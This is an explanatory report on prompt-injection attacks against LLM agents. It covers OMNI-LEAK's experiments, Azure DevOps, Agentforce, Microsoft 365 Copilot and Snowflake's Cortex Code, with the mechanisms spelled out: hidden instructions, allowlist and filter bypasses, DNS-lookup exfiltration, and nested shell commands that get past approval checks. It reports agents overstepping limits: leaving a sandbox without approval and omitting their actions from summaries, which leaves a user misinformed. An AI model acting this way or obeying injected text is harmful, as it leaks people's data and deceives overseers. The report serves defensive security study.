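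Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks. Three described the theft as a step the system had to complete before answering, three cited policy or an audit, three specified a fixed output format that included the numbers, and one combined these approaches. Each attack had an "explicit" version, for an attacker who knew the layout of the tables, and an "implicit" version for one who didn't. The researchers used three databases, with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table. For each attack, version and database, they asked five harmless questions ten times each, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. They counted a run as successful only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address, so sending them to a mistyped address counted as a failure.

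### How many questions until a leak?

The paper reports the expected number of user questions before a successful attack, which it defines as

*E* = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up.

GPT-4.1, for example, leaked the numbers in 12 of its 500 runs with implicit attacks on the smallest database. Dividing 500 by 12 gives 41.7, so *E* is 42. A lower *E* means a more vulnerable system. In the results below from Naik and colleagues, "none" means that no run succeeded.

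| Model | Explicit, 5 rows | Explicit, 20 rows | Explicit, 100 rows | Implicit, 5 rows | Implicit, 20 rows | Implicit, 100 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 | 17 | 9 | 18 | 20 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 42 | 34 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 | none | none | none | none | none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none | none | none | none | none | none |

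Every model except Claude Sonnet 4 failed against at least one attack, but the four that failed did so at very different rates. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers in more than a tenth of its runs in every column. The o4-mini model leaked them only once in 3,000 runs, which is shown by an *E* of 500 in a column of 500 runs.

The attack was harder on GPT-4.1 when the attacker didn't know the table layout, but this made little difference on Gemini 2.5 Flash. So General Analysis's attacker may have needed the token table's name less than one might expect. Database size had no consistent effect on *E*, although even the largest database was tiny compared with a typical company's.

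These figures average over all ten attacks, and some worked far better than others. Against GPT-4.1, the implicit version of the combined attack needed only 10 to 17 questions, while the attacks that required a fixed format almost never worked. An attacker who happened to choose the combined attack would have waited much less time than the averages in the table.

The attacker also has to write the record only once, because *E* counts the employees' questions. Naik and colleagues calculate that a success rate of 1 in 500 could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people. This assumes that everyone asks one question a day, has access to the private data, and retrieves the poisoned record every time, which would be true at few companies. Even then, the chance of a leak within five days would be about 63% if the attempts are independent. A record that stays in the table for months gives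 the attacker many more chances.

Employees might notice an attack because the agent would answer fewer of their questions correctly. Without an attack, GPT-4.1 answered 92–100% of the harmless questions correctly, depending on the database. With an attack in the table, this fell to 62–78%, so most employees would still have received the right answer.

### A strong model in the wrong place

Claude Sonnet 4 often identified the injected text as suspicious, but as the orchestrator it did not reliably protect a cheaper SQL agent. When Naik and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini for the SQL and notification agents, attacks succeeded once every 6 to 16 questions, depending on the version and the database. GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the attacker's instructions in its report to the orchestrator, and the paraphrase no longer looked like an attack.

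With the models swapped, so that Claude Sonnet 4 read the database and GPT-4.1 mini gave the orders, four of the six combinations of version and database leaked nothing. The other two took 84 and 250 questions to leak. In this system, it mattered more which model read the untrusted text first.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record also depended on how the data left the system. In a variation without the notification agent, the attacks told the system to copy the private data into the public table, where the attacker could read it, essentially as in the Supabase demonstration. With an orchestrator above the SQL agent, Claude Sonnet 4 leaked the data about once every 78 questions on the smallest database and once every 450 to 500 on the larger ones. A company that tested only the email attacks would have missed these leaks and concluded that the model was safe. Naik and colleagues suspect that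 training taught the model to distrust suspicious email addresses, but they did not test this.

### Newer models and commercial database agents

Developers released all five of these models in the first half of 2025 and have since replaced them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, tested later models and two commercial products, Databricks Genie and Google's BigQuery agent. In one attack, they planted malicious SQL in places such as table cells and column comments to see whether an agent that read it would include it in its next query.

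They made 25 attempts with each of four models in DB-GPT, an open-source system for analysing data with agents. The attack succeeded 12 times with GPT-5.2, 11 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 6 times each with Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In May 2026, it succeeded in 6 of 25 attempts on BigQuery and in none on Databricks. All four models are newer than those in OMNI-LEAK, but their developers have since released successors.

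Wang and colleagues counted any unauthorised effect as a success, whether or not data reached an outsider, so these much higher rates aren't directly comparable with OMNI-LEAK's. In their main test of DB-GPT, which used DeepSeek-V3.2, 61 of 150 attempts to hijack the agent had some effect, but 16 of those affected only a single response. The comparison between models used only 25 attempts per model, so the differences may be due to chance. The study shows that newer models still act on instructions in database records, but it can't show how often a company would lose data.

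Databricks blocked nearly all the hijacking attempts and often cited its policy when it refused. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that companies should keep security instructions in the model's context throughout a session. But they couldn't inspect the product's internals, so other protections may have contributed.

Both products were much easier to mislead with false information than to control with injected commands. When the researchers planted a document that contradicted the correct source, the agents gave the attacker's preferred answer in 80–88% of attempts. Such an attack leaks no data, but it may lead an analyst to report a false revenue figure to the board. Choi and colleagues found a similar gap.

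The study also describes two ways around access control that need no poisoned record, because the attacker is allowed to use the agent. Many companies connect the agent to the database through one shared account, which can read more than most of its users may. The database doesn't receive the identity of the user making the request, so an employee may obtain a restricted table by asking the agent for it. Passing each user's identity to the database would close this gap.

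The other method works even when every query is permitted. An employee who is allowed to see only totals asks for the tax paid in all regions, and then for the tax paid in all regions except the North. If the North has a single taxpayer, the difference between the two answers is that person's tax bill. Database designers have known about this problem for decades, but an agent given a general task can plan and combine such queries by itself. In the researchers' tests with such tasks, BigQuery revealed protected information in 3 of 25 attempts and Databricks in 1 of 25.

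### A code review with the reviewer's permissions

In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security found that attackers could use a colleague's permissions in the same way through Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing, reviewing, building and releasing code. Microsoft provides an MCP server for the service so that developers can have an agent review a pull request (a proposed code change). *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that hidden text could get such an agent to access sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

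*Invisible Ink* (2026), an article by the security company Secure.com, describes the attack. An attacker with permission to contribute to one project submits a pull request whose description contains text that the website doesn't display. When a reviewer with access to several projects asks an agent to check the change, the MCP server passes the hidden text to the agent. In Manifold's demonstration, the agent approved the change, started a release pipeline in another project, opened a confidential wiki page there, and posted the contents as a comment on the attacker's pull request. It also followed an instruction to leave all this out of its summary for the reviewer. The attack worked with both GitHub's Copilot CLI and Claude Code.

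This attacker had an account and some legitimate access, unlike an outsider who writes a support ticket. The leak still met the same condition, because the attacker could write the description that the agent read and could read the comments that the agent wrote. Azure DevOps checked the agent's requests against the reviewer's permissions, which allowed all of them.

Microsoft had already added a defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. It covered pipeline output and wiki pages but not pull request descriptions. Extending it to those descriptions would probably make the attack harder, but Supabase's experience with a similar warning suggests it would not stop every attempt. By 22 July, Microsoft had acknowledged the report but not released a fix.

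Secure.com recommends giving a reviewing agent access only to the project under review. This should work well, because the attacker can already see most of that project and would gain little from an agent confined to it. A support agent is harder to restrict, since it may need to read every customer's tickets even though each customer is entitled to see only their own.

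## How does the data reach the attacker?

In the Supabase and Azure DevOps demonstrations, the attackers collected the stolen data from a ticket and a pull request they could already open. An outsider who has only filled in a sales enquiry form has no such access, so the data has to leave the company another way. Researchers have found several ways to get data out of Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails, files and chats. They got around the controls that both products already had on outgoing data.

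### Four kinds of outbound channel

A control can stop or record only the traffic that passes through it, so it matters which machine makes the request that carries the data.

| Outbound channel | Who makes the request | Controls that could detect or block it |
|---|---|---|
| A record the attacker can read | The agent writes the record with a permitted tool, and the attacker opens it later | The application's permissions and its log of changes |
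| A message or web request sent by a tool | The server that runs the tool, which often belongs to the vendor | Human approval, a list of permitted recipients, the vendor's logs |
| An image or link in the agent's answer | The user's browser, immediately for an image and after a click for a link | The vendor's filter on answers, the browser's rules for the page, the company's web filter |
| A domain-name lookup | The user's computer or the vendor's server, whichever looks up the name | The name server that this machine uses |

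Network monitoring does little to help when the agent writes the data into a record that the attacker can read, because both are using the application in the ordinary way. Far more people than one attacker may also be able to read the data. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026) reports that the firm Glow found images from more than 300 organisations in public code repositories, where AI-assisted code reviews had exposed them.

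A tool's request that carries stolen data may never pass through the company's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail inbox. Hidden text in an email told the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the research service's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. The flaw was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August.

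When the agent's answer includes an image whose address contains stolen text, the browser requests that address to display the image, and the attacker's server records the request. The user sees, at most, a broken image.

Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, traces this technique to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated it on a Bing agent. Links can also carry data to an attacker if someone clicks them. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), one attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot hid data from the user's inbox in a link as invisible characters, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon fixed a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer making links clickable. This fix is thorough, but users of a sales or research assistant often need its links.

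Most vendors therefore keep links and images but restrict where they can lead. One common restriction is a content security policy, in which a website gives the browser a list of addresses from which the page may load images and other material. The browser enforces the list regardless of what the model writes, so it protects better than a warning in the prompt. Willison considers the outbound channel generally the easiest of the trifecta's three conditions to remove. Researchers' attacks on Agentforce before and after Salesforce tightened its allowlist test how easy this is in practice.

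### Agentforce before the change: ForcedLeak

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its public website. Whatever a visitor types becomes a "lead", the record of a possible customer. The form's description field accepts up to 42,000 characters, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), so it can hold far more text than an ordinary enquiry needs.

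In 2025, the security company Noma tested whether an outsider could use this field to steal data. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, Noma's researchers first asked the agent general-knowledge questions unrelated to Salesforce. The agent answered, which suggested that it would also accept other tasks outside its job. The researchers then submitted a lead with instructions in the description. When an employee asked Agentforce to process the lead, the agent also carried out the hidden instructions, The Hacker News (2025) reports. It searched the customer records and put the results in an image address.

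Salesforce's content security policy was meant to block the browser from requesting images from unknown sites, but it still allowed a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and browsers then treated Noma's server as trusted. Varonis, a data security company, points out that data sent to such a domain can leave without triggering the usual outbound-traffic alerts.

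The browser had enforced the policy correctly, but an allowlist contains domain names, and if a domain's registration lapses, whoever registers it next controls it. Someone has to keep checking that every domain on the list still belongs to the organisation the company meant to trust.

On 28 July 2025, Noma reported the flaw, which received a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back control of the expired domain, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* notes. On 8 September it began enforcing Trusted URLs for Agentforce, which stopped agents from sending output to addresses outside the trusted list, according to BeyondMachines. Customers who need other outside addresses have to add them, Dataconomy (2025) reports. Each customer therefore maintains its own list and could likewise leave an expired domain on it.

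### Agentforce after the change: SalesBleed

In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that Capsule Security had found another flaw that could leak data from Agentforce through public forms. On 24 September 2026, Zenity published a set of weaknesses it called SalesBleed.

Zenity's attack began with the same Web-to-Lead form as Noma's. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how an agent routinely processing the lead quietly queried customer records for company names and deal sizes. The attacker had no Salesforce account, and no employee had to click anything. The Trusted URLs control was on and would have removed an untrusted address from the agent's answer, but the data evaded it by leaving through domain-name lookups.

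Zenity reported the weaknesses in June, nine months after Salesforce started enforcing the allowlist, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August. The researchers chose company names and deal sizes only as an example. In the report Poireault quotes, they say the instructions could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts.

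三村 (2026), *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, adds that the same weaknesses let an attacker post phishing messages to the company's Slack chat through Agentforce. The messages appear to come from a tool that employees trust, so although they carry no stolen data themselves, they could persuade an employee to enter a password on the attacker's site.

The two cases are not a controlled experiment, because different researchers carried them out about a year apart and Salesforce may have changed other parts of the product in between. But the entry point and the kind of data at risk stayed the same, while the route by which data left changed. The allowlist was worth having because it closed the route that had cost Noma $5. However, it restricted only web addresses, so data could still leave through another kind of request.

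### Why a name lookup carries data

Computers connect to each other using numerical addresses, so a browser must look up the address that matches a website's name before it can connect. It sends this query to a resolver, a name server that the company or its internet provider usually runs. If the resolver has no stored answer, it forwards the query to the name server responsible for that domain, which the domain's owner controls.

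The owner of a domain can create any number of longer names ending in it. When someone looks up a longer name for the first time, only the owner's server can confirm whether it exists, so the resolver has to send that server the full name. If the name contains encoded stolen text, the owner receives the text as soon as the query arrives, whatever the server answers. The browser never needs to load a page or an image.

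A firewall that blocks every connection from a computer to the attacker can still let data out through a lookup, because the computer contacts only its usual resolver, which then contacts the attacker's server. The resolver is the best place to stop this, since it receives the full name and can log it or refuse to look up unfamiliar domains. If the lookup starts on the vendor's server, it goes to the vendor's resolver and doesn't appear in the customer's logs.

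Lookups are a narrow channel. Suppose each name has room for 60 characters of encoded data, and each character can be one of 64 symbols. A choice among 64 symbols conveys 6 bits, so one lookup carries

60 × 6 ÷ 8 = 45 bytes.

Each lookup carries up to 45 bytes, so sending *N* bytes takes *N* ÷ 45 lookups, rounded up. One megabyte (1,000,000 bytes) takes about 22,000 lookups. Domain names are not case-sensitive, so a practical encoding would fit somewhat fewer bytes in each lookup and need more lookups.

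Someone stealing a large customer database this way would be fairly easy to notice. Ordinary websites use a modest number of names, and most of them recur. A megabyte of stolen data produces 22,000 different, random-looking names under the same domain. Spread over a whole day, that is still one lookup every four seconds. An attacker who sent only 100 a day would need more than seven months to send the same megabyte. A company can catch this by counting how many new names its computers look up under each domain, without decoding any of them.

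An attack that relies on the agent's answers is also limited because the model would have to write about 1.3 million characters of encoded text for each megabyte of data. An agent with a code interpreter, such as the one AWS offers, could use a program to produce that text, but the number of lookups would be the same.

A 16-character password takes up 16 bytes, so it easily fits in one DNS lookup, as does a six-digit login code. One unfamiliar name among the many thousands that a company's computers look up every day won't set off an alarm based on volume. Blocking that lookup requires a resolver that blocks any domain not known to be trustworthy, which is harder to run because employees visit new sites all the time. With a working password, the attacker may be able to log in and download the megabyte over an ordinary web connection.

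Sales data falls between these extremes. A company name and a deal size often fit within 45 bytes, so stealing a company's 200 largest deals might take only about 200 lookups. An alarm set to detect the theft of a database could easily miss that, although a competitor would value the list more than most of the database. Counting lookups is therefore a reasonable defence against bulk theft but a poor one against the theft of short, valuable data. It is safer to keep passwords and access tokens out of the data that the agent can read.

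### Two ways out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft also relied on an allowlist for images, and in two separate cases researchers bypassed it through Microsoft's own services, without buying a domain or using name lookups.

*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes the earlier case, catalogued publicly as CVE-2025-32711. The security company Aim sent an employee an email from outside the organisation. The employee did not have to open it, because Copilot searches the mailbox whenever a question seems to call for it. The researchers made the email long, with sections on common workplace subjects such as onboarding and leave, so that it would match many different questions and Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it.

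The email had to pass several protections. Microsoft used a classifier to detect injected instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through. Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised the usual way of writing a link or image and missed an equivalent form. The model could then write an image address containing the most sensitive item it had retrieved.

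The content security policy then blocked the browser from loading an image from the researchers' server, so the researchers searched the policy's allowed domains for one that would make the request for them. A SharePoint service would do so, but only if the victim first accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. A Microsoft Teams service did not require this. The policy allowed the browser to request the image through Teams, which fetched it from the researchers' server and delivered the data in the process.

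Varonis disclosed the other case a year later in *SearchLeak* (2026). The vulnerability, CVE-2026-42824, let an attacker steal data from Copilot's enterprise search after a single click. The attacker sent the victim a link to a genuine Microsoft site and put instructions in the part of the address meant for search terms. Clicking the link opened Copilot and submitted the instructions as if the victim had typed them. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack therefore didn't depend on the model mistaking an email for a command.

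Here too, Microsoft had a filter that converted dangerous formatting into harmless plain text. The filter ran only when the answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer piece by piece as the model wrote it. The browser therefore requested the image before the filter removed it. Varonis concludes that vendors must clean the output as it is displayed.

The image address pointed to Bing, which was on Copilot's allowlist. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given web address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. In this case, they fetched a picture from the researchers' server, and the picture's address contained the subject line of one of the victim's emails. Subject lines sometimes include login codes, so even this small amount of data could help an attacker take over an account.

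Both attacks got past the content security policy because it covers only the browser's own requests. The browser contacted a Microsoft domain, and a Microsoft server contacted the attacker. A company's web filter would have recorded what looked like ordinary traffic between an employee's computer and Microsoft. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* suggests that administrators look for unusual connections to Bing's image services, which could help a company that logs full web addresses. More generally, Varonis recommends treating any allowed domain that fetches addresses on request as a possible outbound channel.

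Microsoft could have made that check earlier. Bing was already on Copilot's image allowlist when Ravia published the list in 2025, a year before Varonis disclosed how an attacker could use Bing's place on it.

Microsoft's severity scores make the two cases look more different than their mechanisms do. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 and the one-click chain 6.5, although it also labelled the chain critical. The threat analysis that describes ShadowLeak and The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) report that the US National Vulnerability Database gave both 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft scored the one-click chain lower because the victim had to act, whereas the database assessed it as needing no interaction. Requiring a click makes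 the attack only slightly harder when the link leads to a genuine Microsoft site, because ordinary phishing filters would not normally block it.

Microsoft fixed both flaws on its own servers, and neither is known to have had victims. Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in commercial use. Aim reported it privately in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed the fix in May, before the attack was disclosed publicly in June. Ravia knew of no setting that administrators could have used to prevent the attack in the meantime.

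### The same product in December 2026

Aim's research team, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, has since found more ways to get data out of Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three on 3 December 2026, all of which start with an email and need no click. The data leaves through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft fixed the three flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knows of no attacks on real victims.

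According to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), the image request again reached the attacker's server through Bing. Microsoft had fixed the chain that Varonis reported, but an allowed domain with many features can offer more than one way to forward a request. Removing Bing from the list of allowed domains would close all of these routes, but it would also block any Bing images that Copilot displays for legitimate reasons.

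The channel that used code did not depend on the browser's allowlist. Copilot can run code in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outbound traffic, but AIAIAI.FYI reports that traffic could still get out.

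## How did a text file run malware through Snowflake's coding agent?

In the Agentforce and Copilot attacks, data could only leave through the agent's own output. In February 2026, the security firm PromptArmor used a text file to make Snowflake's coding agent, then named Cortex Code, run a program PromptArmor had supplied. In the demonstration, the program copied and then deleted every table in a Snowflake account.

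Snowflake had released the product on 2 February. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI (General availability)* (2026) describes it as a command-line tool for querying data and building applications, which users can extend with their own tools and subagents. A subagent is a second agent that takes over part of a task and reports back. PromptArmor found the vulnerability two days after the release and reported it to Snowflake on 5 February.

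### From a README to deleted tables

PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes an attack that begins when a developer starts Cortex Code, turns on its sandbox, and asks for help with a code repository found online. Cortex Code sends a subagent to explore the files. The subagent opens the README, the text file that introduces most software projects. At the bottom, it reads instructions to run a command.

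The command downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. Cortex Code was supposed to ask the developer before running such a command, but it ran this one without asking and outside the sandbox. The script then found the login tokens that Cortex Code had stored on the computer and used them to send SQL to Snowflake as the developer. PromptArmor adds that if the victim had been an administrator, the script could also have created accounts for the attacker or locked legitimate users out.

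The instructions could have been in a web search result, a database record or the output of another command instead of a README, so an analyst who only used Cortex Code to read customer records was exposed too. The attack worked in both sandbox modes and against users who had never turned the sandbox on.

The attack succeeded about half the time, though PromptArmor does not report the number of runs or the model. That success rate is still high for an attack in a public repository, where many people may come across it. If five developers asked the agent about the same repository and their runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 97%.

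MITRE's *Improper Command Detection Logic Allows RCE in Cortex Code Command-Line Interface* (2026) lists the flaw in the public vulnerability catalogue as CVE-2026-6442, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10. Snowflake set that score itself, and NIST's *CVE-2026-6442 Detail* (2026) has no separate assessment. Snowflake rated the attack's complexity as high, which means that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. A model's variable behaviour arguably fits that description. If the complexity were rated low and nothing else changed, the score would be 9.6. For a company whose developers often open outside repositories, the higher score better reflects the risk of an attack that succeeds once in two attempts. When the entry appeared on 16 April, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

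### How the approval check missed the command

A single shell line can contain several commands. Cortex Code split each line the model wrote into separate commands and checked them against a built-in list of safe ones. If every command was on the list, the line ran immediately. Otherwise, the developer had to approve it.

A shell also lets users nest one command inside another, so that the outer command uses the inner one's output. Cortex Code did not check commands nested in one particular way. The attacker used it to nest the download inside a harmless command that prints text. Cortex Code checked only the harmless command and approved the whole line.

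Snowflake's public bulletin, *CVE-2026-6442*, attributes the flaw to improper validation of commands, an ordinary programming error. The checker was conventional software and would have passed the same command every time. The model was unpredictable and did not always follow the README or write the command the attacker wanted.

According to Snowflake's documentation, every command needs approval in the sandbox's "regular" mode, even inside the sandbox, so users had good reason to expect a prompt. But developers who chose that mode to be cautious got no more protection from this attack than those who left the sandbox off.

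### Was it ever a sandbox?

Some legitimate commands don't work in a sandbox because they need a network connection or a file outside the project. Cortex Code therefore let the agent attach a flag to a command to request that it run outside the sandbox. The developer was supposed to see the request and approve or reject it. In PromptArmor's attack, the README got the model to set the flag. Cortex Code used the same checker to determine whether to prompt the developer, and the checker had already classified the command as safe, so the command ran outside the sandbox without a prompt.

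The approval prompt was the only thing that kept a misled agent inside the sandbox, so one error disabled both protections. A security team might have counted them as two separate layers.

Programmers in the Hacker News thread *Snowflake AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* objected to the word "escapes". One argued that if the program in the sandbox can request to run without it, "it is not a sandbox". Another thought the core issue was that the security boundary lay inside the agent's loop, where text the agent reads can influence it.

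The sandbox did restrict the commands that ran inside it. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* explains that the feature relies on isolation built into the operating system, which applies whatever the model writes. PromptArmor's command ran outside the sandbox, so it didn't have to break that isolation. Snowflake's stated aim was to keep the agent from modifying files accidentally, and a sandbox can do that reasonably well even if the agent can ask to run commands outside it. An agent that is about to overwrite the wrong file by mistake usually has no reason to ask first. But an attacker can put the request in the injected instructions, so the commenters were right that the feature didn't deserve to be called a sandbox as a defence against prompt injection.

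Users could already change one setting so that a command that can't run inside the sandbox fails, unless they have listed it as an exception. PromptArmor confirms that this would have prevented the escape. But by default, the agent can still ask to run commands outside the sandbox. Companies can use a central policy file to force the sandbox on for all their developers, although the options listed in Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* do not include one that prevents commands from running outside it.

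Closing it might not have protected the data. Under the defaults in Snowflake's current documentation, a sandboxed command can write only to the project's folder, but it can read any file and contact any domain. A script confined this way could not install itself elsewhere on the computer, but it could still read a token from a file and send it to the attacker, who could then log in from another machine. To prevent that, the developer also has to specify which files are off limits and which domains are allowed. Few people who turn on a sandbox will expect to have to do this. Snowflake still labels the feature experimental.

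### The agent's role and the program's login

Developers can restrict the role that Cortex Code uses for SQL, for instance to one that can read tables but not change them. This did not restrict the malware, because the setting applies to queries the agent sends, and the script sent its own queries using Cortex Code's login. According to PromptArmor, that login carried the developer's full access regardless of the agent's role.

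The login was available to steal because it had been stored to save the user from signing in repeatedly. Users sign in to Snowflake through a browser by default, and Snowflake's *Managing/Using federated authentication* explains that the software can store the result and reuse it instead of prompting the user for every new connection. According to Snowflake's *Authenticating connections*, one of the company's drivers can also store the tokens from multi-factor sign-in, in which a user confirms a login with a second device. A script that copies a stored token doesn't have to pass the second-device check, because that check happens at sign-in.

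Snowflake also offers access tokens that work for a single role, and recommends them to users who want to limit access this way. If the script had stolen a token for a read-only role, it could have copied the tables but not deleted them. But a thief could keep using such a token for months, even if the user had followed Snowflake's advice to set an expiry of at most 90 days.

Since then, Snowflake has introduced a limit meant specifically for agents. Snowflake's *Governed AI for Every Builder* (2026) promised that an agent would no longer be "implicitly trusted with everything the user's credentials permit". The feature, called Restricted Session Scope, sets a ceiling. If *U* is the set of things the user may do and *S* is the set the ceiling allows, the agent may do only what is in both:

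*U* ∩ *S*.

For example, an administrator could let agents read all the company's databases but write only to a test database. Desai demonstrates in *Get Started with Snowflake CoCo CLI* how a developer can also restrict a single session to reading. The developer cannot relax that restriction until the next session.

It is less clear whether the ceiling would stop a script with a stolen login. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* states that a ceiling set by an administrator's session policy applies only while an agent is active. Snowflake determines whether an agent is active from how the session started and how the user logged in, according to its *Agent identity* page. Sessions that come through Snowflake's own coding agent automatically count as agent sessions, while a session opened with an ordinary access token usually does not. Neither page explains how Snowflake would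 classify a script that reuses the coding agent's stored login. If Snowflake treated the script as the human user, the script would have the user's full access.

Another version of the feature attaches the ceiling to the token, so the ceiling applies to every session opened with that token, whether or not Snowflake detects an agent. A thief who copies the token is therefore restricted too. This is the right design for the theft that PromptArmor demonstrated, but Snowflake describes it for applications that obtain a special token to act for a user, not for developers who sign in to the coding agent through a browser.

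### A warning about a command that had already run

In one of PromptArmor's runs, the subagent exploring the repository started a second subagent, which executed the malicious command. The second subagent reported to the first, which reported to the main agent, but one of these reports left out that the command had run. The main agent then told the user that it had found a malicious command in the repository and advised against running it.

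A model writes these reports as summaries, and anything a summary leaves out doesn't reach the next agent. In the OMNI-LEAK experiments, a weaker model's paraphrase removed the signs that a request came from an attacker. In the Snowflake run, the main agent detected the attack but still misinformed the user, because it had no information that the attack had succeeded.

The mistake matters because the user needed to act quickly. Snowflake tells users to revoke a compromised access token immediately and check their query history for suspicious activity, but someone who has just read that the agent caught the attack has no reason to do either. An administrator might not notice right away, because the account-wide query history can lag by up to 45 minutes, and a script could delete many tables in that time.

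PromptArmor saw this happen in one run and does not estimate how often it would recur. It should be fairly easy to fix, though. The harness ran the command and had a log entry for it, including the flag that took it out of the sandbox. It could show users a list of the commands that ran, so they wouldn't have to rely on a model's summary of another model's summary.

### Can a list of safe commands work?

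In *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware*, a commentary on PromptArmor's report, Willison (2026) described seeing similar lists of approved command patterns in many agent tools and not trusting them "at all". Willison considered it safer to assume that a command can do anything its process has permission to do, and to restrict the process with a sandbox that operates outside the agent.

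This distrust makes technical sense because a shell is a full programming language, with many ways for one command to start another. A checker has to predict from a command's text what the shell will do, and if the shell interprets the text differently, an attacker may be able to get a command past the checker.

Later entries in Snowflake's *Cortex Code changelog* suggest that the problem went beyond one oversight. Version 1.1.53 fixed a case in which, after a user approved a program once, Cortex Code could approve later uses of it that sent data to a network address or wrote to an unexpected file. In October 2026, almost eight months after Snowflake fixed the flaw PromptArmor had reported, version 1.2.18 fixed another gap involving nested commands. Some of the rules that users or administrators write to block certain commands or require approval for them had missed commands nested inside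 others when quotation marks came first.

Even a checker that interpreted every shell command correctly would need a definition of "safe". Snowflake's agent prints files without asking. This is safe in the sense that printing a file doesn't change it, but if the file contains a password, the model now has it, and a misled agent may pass it on through another tool.

Lists of forbidden commands are weaker still. Snowflake's guide for administrators includes a sample policy that blocks one program for deleting files and two for downloading them. The filter checks only the first word of a command. The policy allows Python, which can delete and download files in a few lines of code. A list that permits a few programs and blocks the rest works better, but developers would soon want their build tools on it, and build tools run whatever commands the project's files contain.

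The lists are still useful. If the agent asked before showing the contents of every folder, developers would stop reading the prompts, as Supabase warned about its own approval step. A list also catches some of the agent's own mistakes. The strict sandboxes Willison prefers block legitimate commands, which is why Snowflake built the exit, and somebody has to decide in advance which files and sites each project needs. I think a list is a reasonable way to reduce prompts inside a sandbox, but it doesn't justify running the agent without the sandbox.

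Snowflake similarly concedes that Auto mode, a newer option, "isn't a security boundary" and should not be the only control in a sensitive environment. In this mode, routine actions run without a prompt, and a second model compares all other actions with what the user asked for. If that model fails to respond, the user gets the normal prompt.

### What the fix changed

Snowflake confirmed the vulnerability on 12 February and released a fix in version 1.0.25 on 28 February, 26 days after the product's launch. The two companies disclosed the flaw on 16 March. The update installs automatically the next time the user starts the program, and administrators can set a minimum version so that older copies cannot run.

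Much less is public about how the fix works. In its bulletin, Snowflake identifies the faulty validation and the affected versions but does not describe the new check. The changelog goes from version 1.0.17 on 19 February to 1.0.28 on 2 March, with no entry for 1.0.25. Snowflake published a longer advisory on its community site, but reading it requires an account. The openly available material doesn't show whether the program now examines every nested command, asks about any line it can't fully interpret, or only recognises the form that PromptArmor used. A commenter on Hacker News asked the same question in March and predicted that a narrow patch would lead to another bypass. The October fix doesn't answer the question because it concerned a different set of rules.

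The agent can still ask to run a command outside the sandbox, and by default the user still decides whether to allow it. So the fix appears to have repaired the check that triggers the prompt without removing the agent's option to leave the sandbox.

PromptArmor also criticised the lack of "workspace trust", a warning that many coding tools show before an agent starts work in an unfamiliar folder. Snowflake's desktop version has this feature, and Snowflake's *Security* says the agent stays disabled there until the user accepts the folder. The warning would probably have done little against this attack, because the developer wanted help with the repository and would have had to accept the folder to get it. It is more useful when opening a folder is enough to run hostile code. In September 2026, Snowflake fixed a flaw of this kind on Windows, where starting the command-line agent inside an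 untrusted repository could run a malicious program stored there, even if nobody had misled the model.

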